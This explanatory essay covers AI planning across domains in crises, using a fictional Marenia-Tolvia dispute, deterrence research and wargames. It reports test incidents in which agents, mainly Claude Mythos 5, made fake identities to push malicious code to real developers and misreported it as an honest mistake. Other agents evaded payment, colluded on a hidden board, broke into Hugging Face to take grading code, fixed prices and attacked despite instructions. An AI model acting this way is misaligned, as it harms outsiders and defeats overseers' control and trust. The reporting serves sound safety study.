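In July 2026, agents crossed from one domain into another outside a game. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well seven models could hack. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network AISI had built. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It did not tell them to avoid using the internet or deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

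In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. It did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get the data by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that a machine in the test network downloaded software from a public project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The project's developers had no connection with the test. The agent submitted a change to the project with malicious code hidden in it. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through trusted software, as NotPetya did through an accounting program.

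The agent needed approval from a maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project accepts. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. It continued until it had used up its text allowance for the run.

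The maintainers never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It also said that several attempts had nearly succeeded, and that people's vigilance had stopped them.

The agent's goal stayed within the cyber domain, but the agent needed a person's approval and used social action to get it. Marenia's cyber agency could not do this as easily, because the information office has its own staff and needs separate permission. An agent with internet access has tools for several domains from the start, and nobody has to approve its move from one to another. If the agency told an agent to slow Tolvia's cranes and the port's software proved secure, the agent might start deceiving the port's engineers before any minister knew about it.

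Mythos 5 had crossed into the economic domain in a separate test that Anthropic ran and one of its partners built. Anthropic reports that the agent was trying to publish a malicious package in a public software library. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment credentials to buy a number. When this failed, it found a way to register without paying. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the agent used a password from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

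In both cases the agents seem to have improvised, moving to another domain when they met an obstacle. There is no sign that they compared combinations of actions in advance, as a joint planner would. But improvising still led from a hacking exercise to fraud, so an agent may not need much strategic skill to cause effects in domains its operators never considered.

### Running the attack again

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own researchers later examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. The agent had called the people it was targeting "personas". The researchers condensed the run, up to just before the malicious submission, into a summary, as agents routinely do with their work on long tasks. They added facts indicating that the maintainer was real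 and unconnected with the test, then let the model continue from the summary in a fully simulated environment. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

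Six of the seven models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what the models acknowledged and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

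Mythos 5 also gave more bad reasons than the other models for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument. Every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

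To measure how common such attacks are, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts and specified a permitted target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. For cases where a model did not try, it also shows the main reason for stopping stated in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

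| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
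| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate of attempted attacks can reflect practical obstacles rather than restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it met or expected such obstacles, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might have overcome them.

The improvement in Anthropic's later models is also hard to interpret. They were much more likely to recognise that the exercise was testing their alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected a test.

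GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the limits of its assigned task, and in tests before the model's release they were more frequent than those of earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

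### Agents that found one another

AISI meant the agents in its July test to work independently, but one left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale that month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A brief investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that some 700 of them took part in the break-in. They appeared to be trying more to find out how the evaluation would score them than to steal the answers. OpenAI,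 quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, also said that five agents had used the work of others to run commands on the company's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and obtained its private grading code.

The pricing programs could coordinate only through the prices they saw. OpenAI's agents, which already had similar tasks, lacked a way to communicate and created one themselves. So a government that divided its AI planning among several agents and tried to keep them apart could not rely on them to decide separately. However, OpenAI's agents were all working on cyber tasks, and METR's figures are not evidence that agents would divide a campaign among themselves across domains.

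AI agents do not always coordinate. Anthropic examined four other incidents in which its models entered real systems during tests. Each involved only one agent at a time, and none of those agents tried to contact others.

### Running a business for profit

Hacking tests ask a model to break into computer systems, so bad behaviour in them might not carry over to ordinary work. Simulated businesses provide some evidence on whether it does. In Vending-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and answering messages from customers and suppliers. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to finish with as much money as possible.

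Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had earned more in the test than any earlier model, partly by dishonest means. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it misled suppliers to get better terms. In a version with several competing businesses, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Unlike the Q-learning programs, which could not communicate, Opus 4.6 could write to its competitors and propose price-fixing, using a social action for an economic goal.

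Anthropic reports that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, also found reasons to join in price-fixing in a business evaluation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Mythos 5 showed a similar gap between what it acknowledged when asked and what it did during the task. A planner's answers to questions about ethics or law may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave months into a campaign.

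These tests have a weakness that the hacking incidents lacked, because no real customer lost money and a model could reasonably take an instruction to do whatever it takes as a sign that ruthlessness is part of the game. Real managers rarely give such blunt instructions, though a model trained to achieve a high profit might learn to be ruthless without them.

### Why did the agents do it?

AISI thinks its agents were fundamentally trying to finish the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and the deception resulted from their search for a way to finish. In some runs, faulty instructions made finishing nearly impossible by forbidding access to the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs in which it received these instructions. The faulty instructions cannot fully explain the agents'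 behaviour, because agents also took unauthorised actions in runs where the task could be solved as intended.

There is little evidence that the models had a hidden aim. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further incident as serious as its four. In those four, it found no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The cause looks more like the incomplete objectives that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. Success meant retrieving a piece of data, regardless of the maintainer's trust or time. The models had been trained to care about such things, but they did not always act on that training under the pressure of a long and difficult task.

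Confusion about what was real explains some of the behaviour. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic reran the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real, but it usually kept going when Anthropic reran the situation.

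That excuse is weaker for Mythos 5. In Anthropic's reruns of the software-library incident, it stopped only when it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet. With weaker evidence, it acknowledged the risk of harm more often but acted almost the same. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the task history, were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. This suggests that the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but that working on the task distorted its interpretation.

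Anthropic changed its account for this reason. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the AISI case "a serious failure of alignment".

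Missing safeguards explain how the agents' actions reached real people, but not why the agents attempted them. Anthropic says the cyber filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main incidents, and both organisations point out that the public does not get models in the form they tested. But Marenia's cyber agency could not use a model that refused to hack. It would need at least some of those filters switched off, and would probably give the model internet access and a difficult target. In those respects, the July test was closer to military or intelligence use than to a member of the public asking a chatbot for help.

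## Do the boundaries between domains keep crises from escalating?

If Tolvia's engineers caught Marenia's agent inside the port's software, Tolvia's government could hack something in return, seize a tanker or fire a missile at the Marenian fleet. Many strategists expect the government to hesitate longest over the missile, and they credit this hesitation with keeping disputes over hacking from turning into wars. A joint planner would constantly choose between armed attacks and actions short of them.

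### Threats that cross from one domain to another

Cross-domain deterrence means using a threat of one kind to discourage an action of another kind, such as threatening sanctions in response to hacking. The practice is much older than the name. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) points out that Britain long relied on its navy to deter armies from invading. In 1940 Germany tried to get around that navy by winning control of the air, and later it turned to submarines. Lindsay and Gartzke argue that successful deterrence often has this effect, because a rival that cannot safely challenge a state in one domain looks for another. On this view, fear of war is part of the reason states hack one another so often.

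Lindsay and Gartzke distinguish two uses of a weapon or other tool. "Winning" means getting one's way even if it takes a fight. "Warning" means making one's interests and strength clear enough that both sides can settle without fighting. Soldiers on a border are good for warning because they are hard to withdraw. Aircraft fight well but are less useful for warning because they can easily fly home. Cyber operations, which depend on secrecy, are useful for winning and poor for warning, while nuclear weapons are useful for warning and poor for winning.

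A simple bargaining model shows why the difference matters. Suppose the toll revenue is worth 100, a war would cost each side 10, and the winner would take all of it. If Marenia has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. Tolvia expects 30, so it will concede up to 70. Any deal that gives Marenia between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

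Now suppose Marenia owes much of its strength to secret access to Tolvia's missile network. Tolvia doesn't know this and puts Marenia's chance of winning at 35%. It will therefore concede at most 45, while Marenia still demands at least 50, and they fight over a toll they could have divided. Marenia could prove its strength by revealing the access, but Tolvia would then cut it off. A planner that maximised Marenia's chance of winning would tend to collect such hidden advantages, and each would make a settlement harder to reach.

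### What the public would avenge

A threat to answer hacking with bombs works only if the rival believes it, and survey evidence gives some reason for doubt. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published the best-known study of the firebreak between cyber and military attacks in 2019. In an early account for the political science website Good Authority, they describe showing almost 1,100 Americans a scenario in which someone attacks critical infrastructure in the United States. Some people read about a cyberattack, others about an airstrike and others about a nuclear attack. They varied the damage separately so they could compare reactions to different kinds of attack with the same effects.

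In a survey, 42% of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes for a hypothetical cyberattack that killed thousands of Americans, compared with 55% for a conventional attack and 62% for a nuclear attack that did the same. Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the difference. People may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, it is harder to be sure who launched it, and deaths from a failed water supply come days later, without explosions to frighten anyone. However, *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of covert attacks, notes that people have similar psychological reactions to cyber and conventional terrorism, so the cause remains unclear.

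The firebreak in this survey is a difference of 13 percentage points, and two in five respondents would still have responded to a cyberattack with bombing. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans support retaliation in kind against cyberattacks. As The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022) explains, respondents in that study chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased, and treated billions of dollars of economic damage much like several deaths. The attacker's reasons and the type of target mattered less. Marenia could therefore provoke a harsh response by ruining Tolvia's shipping companies, even if nobody was hurt.

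Public attitudes also make cyber operations easier to start. In a survey described in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, respondents supported cyber operations more than any other form of force tested, which fits a general preference for force that seems precise and limited. People may readily approve a cyberattack even if they would be slow to retaliate for one.

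### Hacking instead of bombing

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, who study cyber conflict, think cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis. In a wargame-style experiment, they gave 400 people a briefing on a crisis between two nuclear-armed states and asked how they would respond. Just over half of the participants were students and a quarter were in the armed forces. The researchers varied whether participants had cyber options and whether the rival seemed to be using cyber operations, with 100 people in each of the four combinations.

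Only 20 of the 400 people wanted to escalate, and having cyber options made little difference to that number, but it did affect how many wanted to de-escalate. When the rival was not hacking, 57% of those with cyber options wanted to de-escalate, compared with 28% of those without. When the rival seemed to be hacking, the figures were 41% and 44%, so the benefit disappeared.

Jensen and Valeriano also scored how aggressive each participant's chosen measures were. About 30% of participants with cyber options chose an above-average level of aggression, compared with 41% to 48% of those without. This suggests that some people chose cyber measures in place of more aggressive ones. But participants recommended measures only once and never had to deal with the rival's response.

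A real crisis in June 2019 followed the same pattern. After Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people and allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers instead. Iran did not respond with violence. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) cites this as evidence that cyber operations can release pressure. But when the two countries went to war less than seven years later, American cyber operations prepared the way for bombing instead of replacing it.

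Healey and Jervis have an explanation that fits both cases. When neither side wants a war, leaders see cyber operations as less threatening than force, because their effects are usually temporary and nobody dies. When war already seems likely, the same properties encourage leaders to strike early. A cyber weapon works best as a surprise and may stop working at any time, so a government that expects to fight has reason to use it at once. Healey and Jervis compare the danger to that of 1914, when armies feared being the last to mobilise.

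They also conclude from Kreps and Schneider's survey that an adversary might decide it can get away with a deadly cyberattack if Americans would not take it as seriously as a bombing. A firebreak that limits retaliation can therefore make an attack more likely.

Healey and Jervis are less sure where cyber conflict is heading, but they suspect that it provokes more conflict. They point out that the main US cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to at least 6,200 in 2018. That growth is weak evidence of instability, though, because the number of computers worth defending also grew. Healey and Jervis also repeatedly compare a surprise cyberattack to Pearl Harbor. Schneider, in an interview in Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), calls such analogies "kind of irresponsible" because they draw attention to worst cases or unlikely events.

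The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* warns policymakers not to count on cyber operations to calm a crisis, partly because nobody has yet used them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals.

### Confidence is more dangerous than fear

Wargames can partly fill that gap. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on one with 580 players in 115 teams, mostly of four to six people. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region. In a second, more serious scenario, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first.

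The researchers gave some teams an exploit, a secret way into the network that controlled the neighbour's nuclear weapons. It would probably stop the neighbour from launching, but nobody knew for how long. Some teams learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own network. Each team had an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither, so the researchers could separate the effect of fear from that of confidence.

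| What the team had | Nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used the exploit in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

Vulnerability mostly made players cautious, although many theorists had expected vulnerable teams to launch first for fear of losing the ability to launch. Of the players with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had led to nuclear restraint. Some doubted that their own weapons would work.

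Players' confidence in exploits was more dangerous. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical, uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario anyway. Of the 43 teams whose written plans described attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 relied on an exploit, and 19 of those 39 combined it with attacks in other domains.

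These results concern joint planning more directly than the surveys do. They show people combining a cyber operation with physical attacks because each seemed to make the other work better. The teams probably overestimated the coupling that the exploit created. A planner that compares thousands of combinations would be prone to the same mistake, because the plans it ranks highest tend to be ones whose value it has overestimated (the optimizer's curse). Marenia's planner might rank an attack on Tolvia's missiles first because it was too confident that the missiles' network would stay down.

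Fear had a slower and less obvious effect. Some vulnerable teams gave junior commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or automated the launch, so that a hacker could not prevent one. One team ordered its commanders to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the control network. Such orders might deter a hacker, but they also mean that a software fault could start a nuclear war.

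The percentages for nuclear use come from only a handful of teams, and no real opponent reacted to their moves. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than they would expect it to be against a network with good backups. The result is best read as a warning about what people do when they believe they have such a weapon.

### When a spy looks like an attacker

Vulnerable teams in the wargame were told what kind of access the neighbour had. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) worries about governments that lack this information. He describes three ways a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces are under attack.

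- It finds spying software in a nuclear control network and takes it for a weapon.
- Software aimed at ordinary military computers spreads by accident into nuclear ones.
- A third country or group breaks in, and the state blames the rival with which it is already in a crisis.

In each case, whoever caused the alarm may have thought the operation fairly harmless. The first case is especially hard to prevent, because it can take a long time to work out what a piece of software does. Even if experts prove that the software can only collect information, someone might use the same vulnerability to install something more harmful.

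A government learns that a missile warning was false when no missile arrives, but it can't rule out a cyberattack on its nuclear weapons the same way, because a good one might leave no trace until the government tries to launch them and cannot. Acton argues that a government which believes this can suspect an attack without any sign of one. That suspicion is dangerous even if such an attack is impossible. Acton doubts that any hacker could permanently disable a state's nuclear forces, and thinks the most a hacker could achieve is a delay.

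The game's finding that vulnerability leads to restraint therefore only partly addresses Acton's argument. It suggests that people do not launch merely because they feel exposed, but it doesn't show what they would do if they mistook spying for an attack during a war.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides by looking at how states build their networks. If a few central hubs control everything, an attacker can be confident of disabling the whole system, which encourages a deliberate first strike. If a state runs nuclear and conventional forces through the same network, an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The safest design has many small nodes, many alternative routes and separate nuclear systems, but it is the most expensive and least efficient.

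Tolvia has no nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applies to its missile trucks. If the trucks receive orders through the network that also carries port traffic, Marenia's operation against the cranes could look to Tolvia like preparation for an attack on the missiles. The cyber agency might not have considered the trucks, because its task was to delay containers.

### Would a planner respect the boundary?

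A firebreak between hacking and bombing depends on the means of attack. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 2019) contrasts thresholds of this kind, such as the taboo on chemical weapons, with those that depend on effects, such as harming civilians or spreading a war to another country. A planner that counts only direct effects has no reason to respect thresholds based on means. Suppose a missile would stop Tolvia's cranes more reliably than malicious software, at the same cost and without killing anyone. The planner would choose the missile, while most governments would at least hesitate.

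One reply is that Tolvia's reaction is also an effect. Suppose that stopping the cranes with a missile is worth 10 to Marenia, and stopping them with software is worth 8 because the software might fail. A war would be worth −20 to Marenia. The chance that Tolvia goes to war is 40% after the missile and 10% after the software.

| Plan | Benefit | True value, after the risk of war | Value if the planner expects a 25% risk either way |
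|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Software | 8 | 6 | 3 |

A planner that ignores the means of attack picks the missile, and one that correctly predicts Tolvia's reaction picks the software. To make that prediction, the planner has to account for people's hesitation about force, but it does not have to share it.

This reply is correct in principle, but the knowledge it requires is scarce. Kreps and Schneider asked about a cyberattack or an airstrike, not about both together. If the cranes stopped on the morning the blockade began, Tolvians might see a single military attack, and the use of software for part of it might not restrain their response. A joint planner would often have reason to combine measures in this way, so it would rely on the firebreak in the cases where there is least evidence that it holds.

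A planner that understood the firebreak well could also abuse it. If Tolvia is slow to answer hacking with force, the best plan may be to hack as hard as possible without provoking a war. Each success would weaken the boundary, because Tolvia and other countries would learn to treat serious hacking as an attack. Marenia's objective covers only the toll dispute, so it leaves out that loss, as it left out the neighbour's grain.

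Marenia could instead impose a fixed rule, such as no physical damage without the cabinet's approval. The planner wouldn't have to predict Tolvia's reaction to follow this rule, but someone would have to define physical damage. If the planner falsifies a ship's navigation data and the ship runs aground, it is unclear whether it used software or force. Schneider places cyber operations with violent effects at an uncertain position on the ladder of escalation, and a planner under pressure to succeed might exploit that uncertainty. Not every AI agent would obey the rule either, since Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked an outsider in a simulation even after explicit instructions not to.

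A planner that is indifferent to the means of attack could sometimes make a crisis calmer. People in the survey were more willing to bomb an enemy over deaths from an airstrike than over the same number of deaths from a cyberattack. A planner that considered only the deaths would be no more likely to retaliate for the airstrike. Experiments with language models as players could test whether today's models behave this way or have picked up human habits from their training.

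Marenia's rival, Tolvia, has a further difficulty because it cannot see the planner's objective. Even if the planner would never fire first, Tolvia won't be confident of that without a persuasive pledge or some kind of inspection.

### Four warning signs or one?

Coordination itself can mislead a rival. Suppose Tolvia's analysts initially think there is a 1% chance that Marenia is about to attack. Within a few days, Marenia freezes bank accounts, the port's software starts to fail, more warships gather and false stories spread about the Tolvian government. The analysts estimate from past crises that each of these signs is three times as likely when an attack is coming as when one isn't.

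A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Each independent sign multiplies the odds by three, so four signs multiply them by 81. The odds become 81 to 99, which is a probability of 45%.

But suppose a joint planner produced all four signs by carrying out one plan to force Tolvia to drop the toll. Once the analysts have seen the first sign, the other three follow from it and add no evidence of an attack. The odds of an attack are then 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

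The difference could decide whether there is a war. If being attacked first would harm Tolvia one and a half times as much as starting an unnecessary war, its best choice is to strike once the probability of an attack passes 40%. At 3% it would wait, but at 45% it would attack a country that only wanted to end a toll.

Joint planning makes this mistake more likely. Four separate ministries would seldom act in the same week by chance, so analysts who learned from past crises would be right to treat four simultaneous signs as alarming. A planner that times its measures to reinforce one another creates the same pattern even when no attack is planned.

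Tolvia could correct for this if it knew that Marenia had such a planner, but it could easily overcorrect, because real attacks need coordination too, as the start of the war on Iran showed. If the four signs together were 20 times as likely before an attack as before a campaign of pressure, the probability of an attack would be 17%. Tolvia can't know whether the right multiplier is three, 20 or 81 without a record of earlier campaigns by joint planners, and no such record exists.

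Analysts in a crisis are also unlikely to favour the lowest estimate. Acton expects a government that fears a cyberattack to assume the worst when the signs are ambiguous. If a control system fails because it is old, its operators may blame hackers rather than admit they neglected it.

### Who did it, and how long is there to find out?

An attack might also come from AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND called "Robot Insurgency". The players, who included current and former officials, acted as advisers to the American president. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible, but a week later in the game the players learned that AI agents outside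 anyone's control had done it and were still spreading.

The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that might require military moves around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a coalition that included China. If the agents had acted on their own, they thought Washington and Beijing would need to work together quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

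Fear of another attack made the choice harder. Players said that uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses. They did find some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The exercise was a set of two-hour discussions designed to find out what officials would want to know, and it did not measure how likely they are to make a mistake. But an attack that nobody ordered is more plausible than it was in 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without instructions to do so, although investigators could trace that attack to a company and an evaluation.

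Tolvia's engineers might need weeks to learn whether the software in the port belongs to Marenia's cyber agency, a criminal gang or an agent that has exceeded its instructions. Meanwhile, Marenia's planner could adjust its next move every few minutes. Tolvia might buy a fast planner of its own to keep up, and the two systems would then react to each other while people on both sides were still trying to establish what had happened first. The teams that automated their nuclear launch similarly accepted less human control to avoid acting too late.

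### Attacking a rival's AI project first

If AI planning were about to give one state a decisive advantage, its rivals might act before the planner was finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on this possibility. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would bring ruinous retaliation. They argue that a state close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all thinking tasks, would threaten every other state because it might gain the power to dominate them, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

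Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. They could start by covertly spoiling a model's training and, if that failed, physically attack data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities and more openness about what happens inside them.

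The theory is a form of cross-domain deterrence, since it uses cyber and physical threats to discourage a research programme. It also relies on states crossing the firebreak between cyber and physical attack if hacking fails. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the argument starts from a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and concludes that they will use force to prevent the threat. The conclusion does not necessarily follow from the forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not go through with it.

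RAND researchers have been the proposal's most persistent critics. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined it soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by a RAND researcher, argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. It also argues that the threat gives each side a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

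That last objection closely resembles the problem of the missiles at a fixed site. A threat to destroy something valuable before it is ready encourages its owner to finish quickly and in secret, which makes the rival more inclined to attack early. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that openness about data centres would reduce the secrecy. But the attacker needs to know how close a model is to some dangerous ability, and that is harder for inspectors to judge than the number of buildings and chips.

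Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that a state at war will attack computing infrastructure, but not whether sabotage could stop a major AI project, because customers with backups elsewhere moved their work there.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different way to remove the incentive to strike first. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Their strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. The rival would then have less to gain from sabotage, and the United States would have less need to attack the rival's AGI project because it could survive whatever the rival built. The idea comes from the Cold War, when weapons that could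 survive a first strike reduced the pressure to strike first.

Resilience appeals to a defender because it doesn't depend on knowing how far the rival has got. But nobody can be sure which new weapons an advanced AI would produce, so a state may not know what it has to survive. Moderately good defences will not do much to reassure a state that fears a decisive breakthrough.

### How one planner could make a settlement easier

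The same ability to compare actions across domains could help two states find a deal. Suppose ending the toll would make Marenia better off by 10 and Tolvia worse off by 6. Giving Tolvia access to Marenia's banks would make Tolvia better off by 9 and Marenia worse off by 4. Neither government will make its concession for nothing, so separate talks on each subject fail. If they trade one concession for the other, Marenia gains 6 overall and Tolvia gains 3.

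Diplomats have always made such exchanges, but a government can miss them when different ministries handle each subject. The finance ministry sees only the drawbacks of opening the banks, while the navy sees only the benefit of a free strait. A planner with information on all the subjects could search far more combinations than a negotiating team. Governments can also share an interest in avoiding a common danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study of the race towards advanced AI, finds that adding risks such as misuse and loss of control to its model could create conditions for cooperation.

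Linking issues can also prevent a deal that the two sides could otherwise have reached. If Marenia refuses to renew a routine fishing agreement until Tolvia drops the toll, the dispute over the toll becomes a dispute over fishing as well. A planner that gains from pressure in every domain would find many opportunities to link issues in this way.

The other possible benefit is that AI could make agreement more common by helping both sides estimate their strength more accurately. In the bargaining example, Marenia and Tolvia fought because they disagreed about who would win. If Tolvia had put Marenia's chance of winning above 40%, it would have conceded more than 50, and they would have reached a deal. Lindsay and Gartzke argue that states with fairly good information about the costs of a major war usually see no reason to start one, and that their remaining quarrels tend to be over smaller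 stakes.

How Marenia gets its information matters, though. An open exchange of facts would narrow the disagreement from both sides, but a planner could probably improve its estimate of Tolvia's missiles more easily by breaking into Tolvia's network. Marenia would then be less likely to overestimate its chances, but Tolvia's engineers might find the intruder and conclude that an attack had begun.

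## How do language models behave in simulated international crises?

To study how AI might handle an international crisis, researchers have language models play the governments or advise them. Jacquelyn Schneider, who helped run the nuclear wargame with human teams, co-authored two influential studies of this kind in 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented nations. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the study, reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict and in some cases used nuclear weapons. The most escalatory model was the only one that had not been trained on human feedback, which is commonly used to make models follow instructions and avoid harm.

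Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed.

Later researchers have used newer models, longer games and more realistic settings. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, builds on Rivera's design but uses possible future conflict zones and actions suited to modern warfare. Two detailed studies from 2026 report seemingly contradictory results on nuclear use. In one, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulated crises. In the other, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation.

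### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

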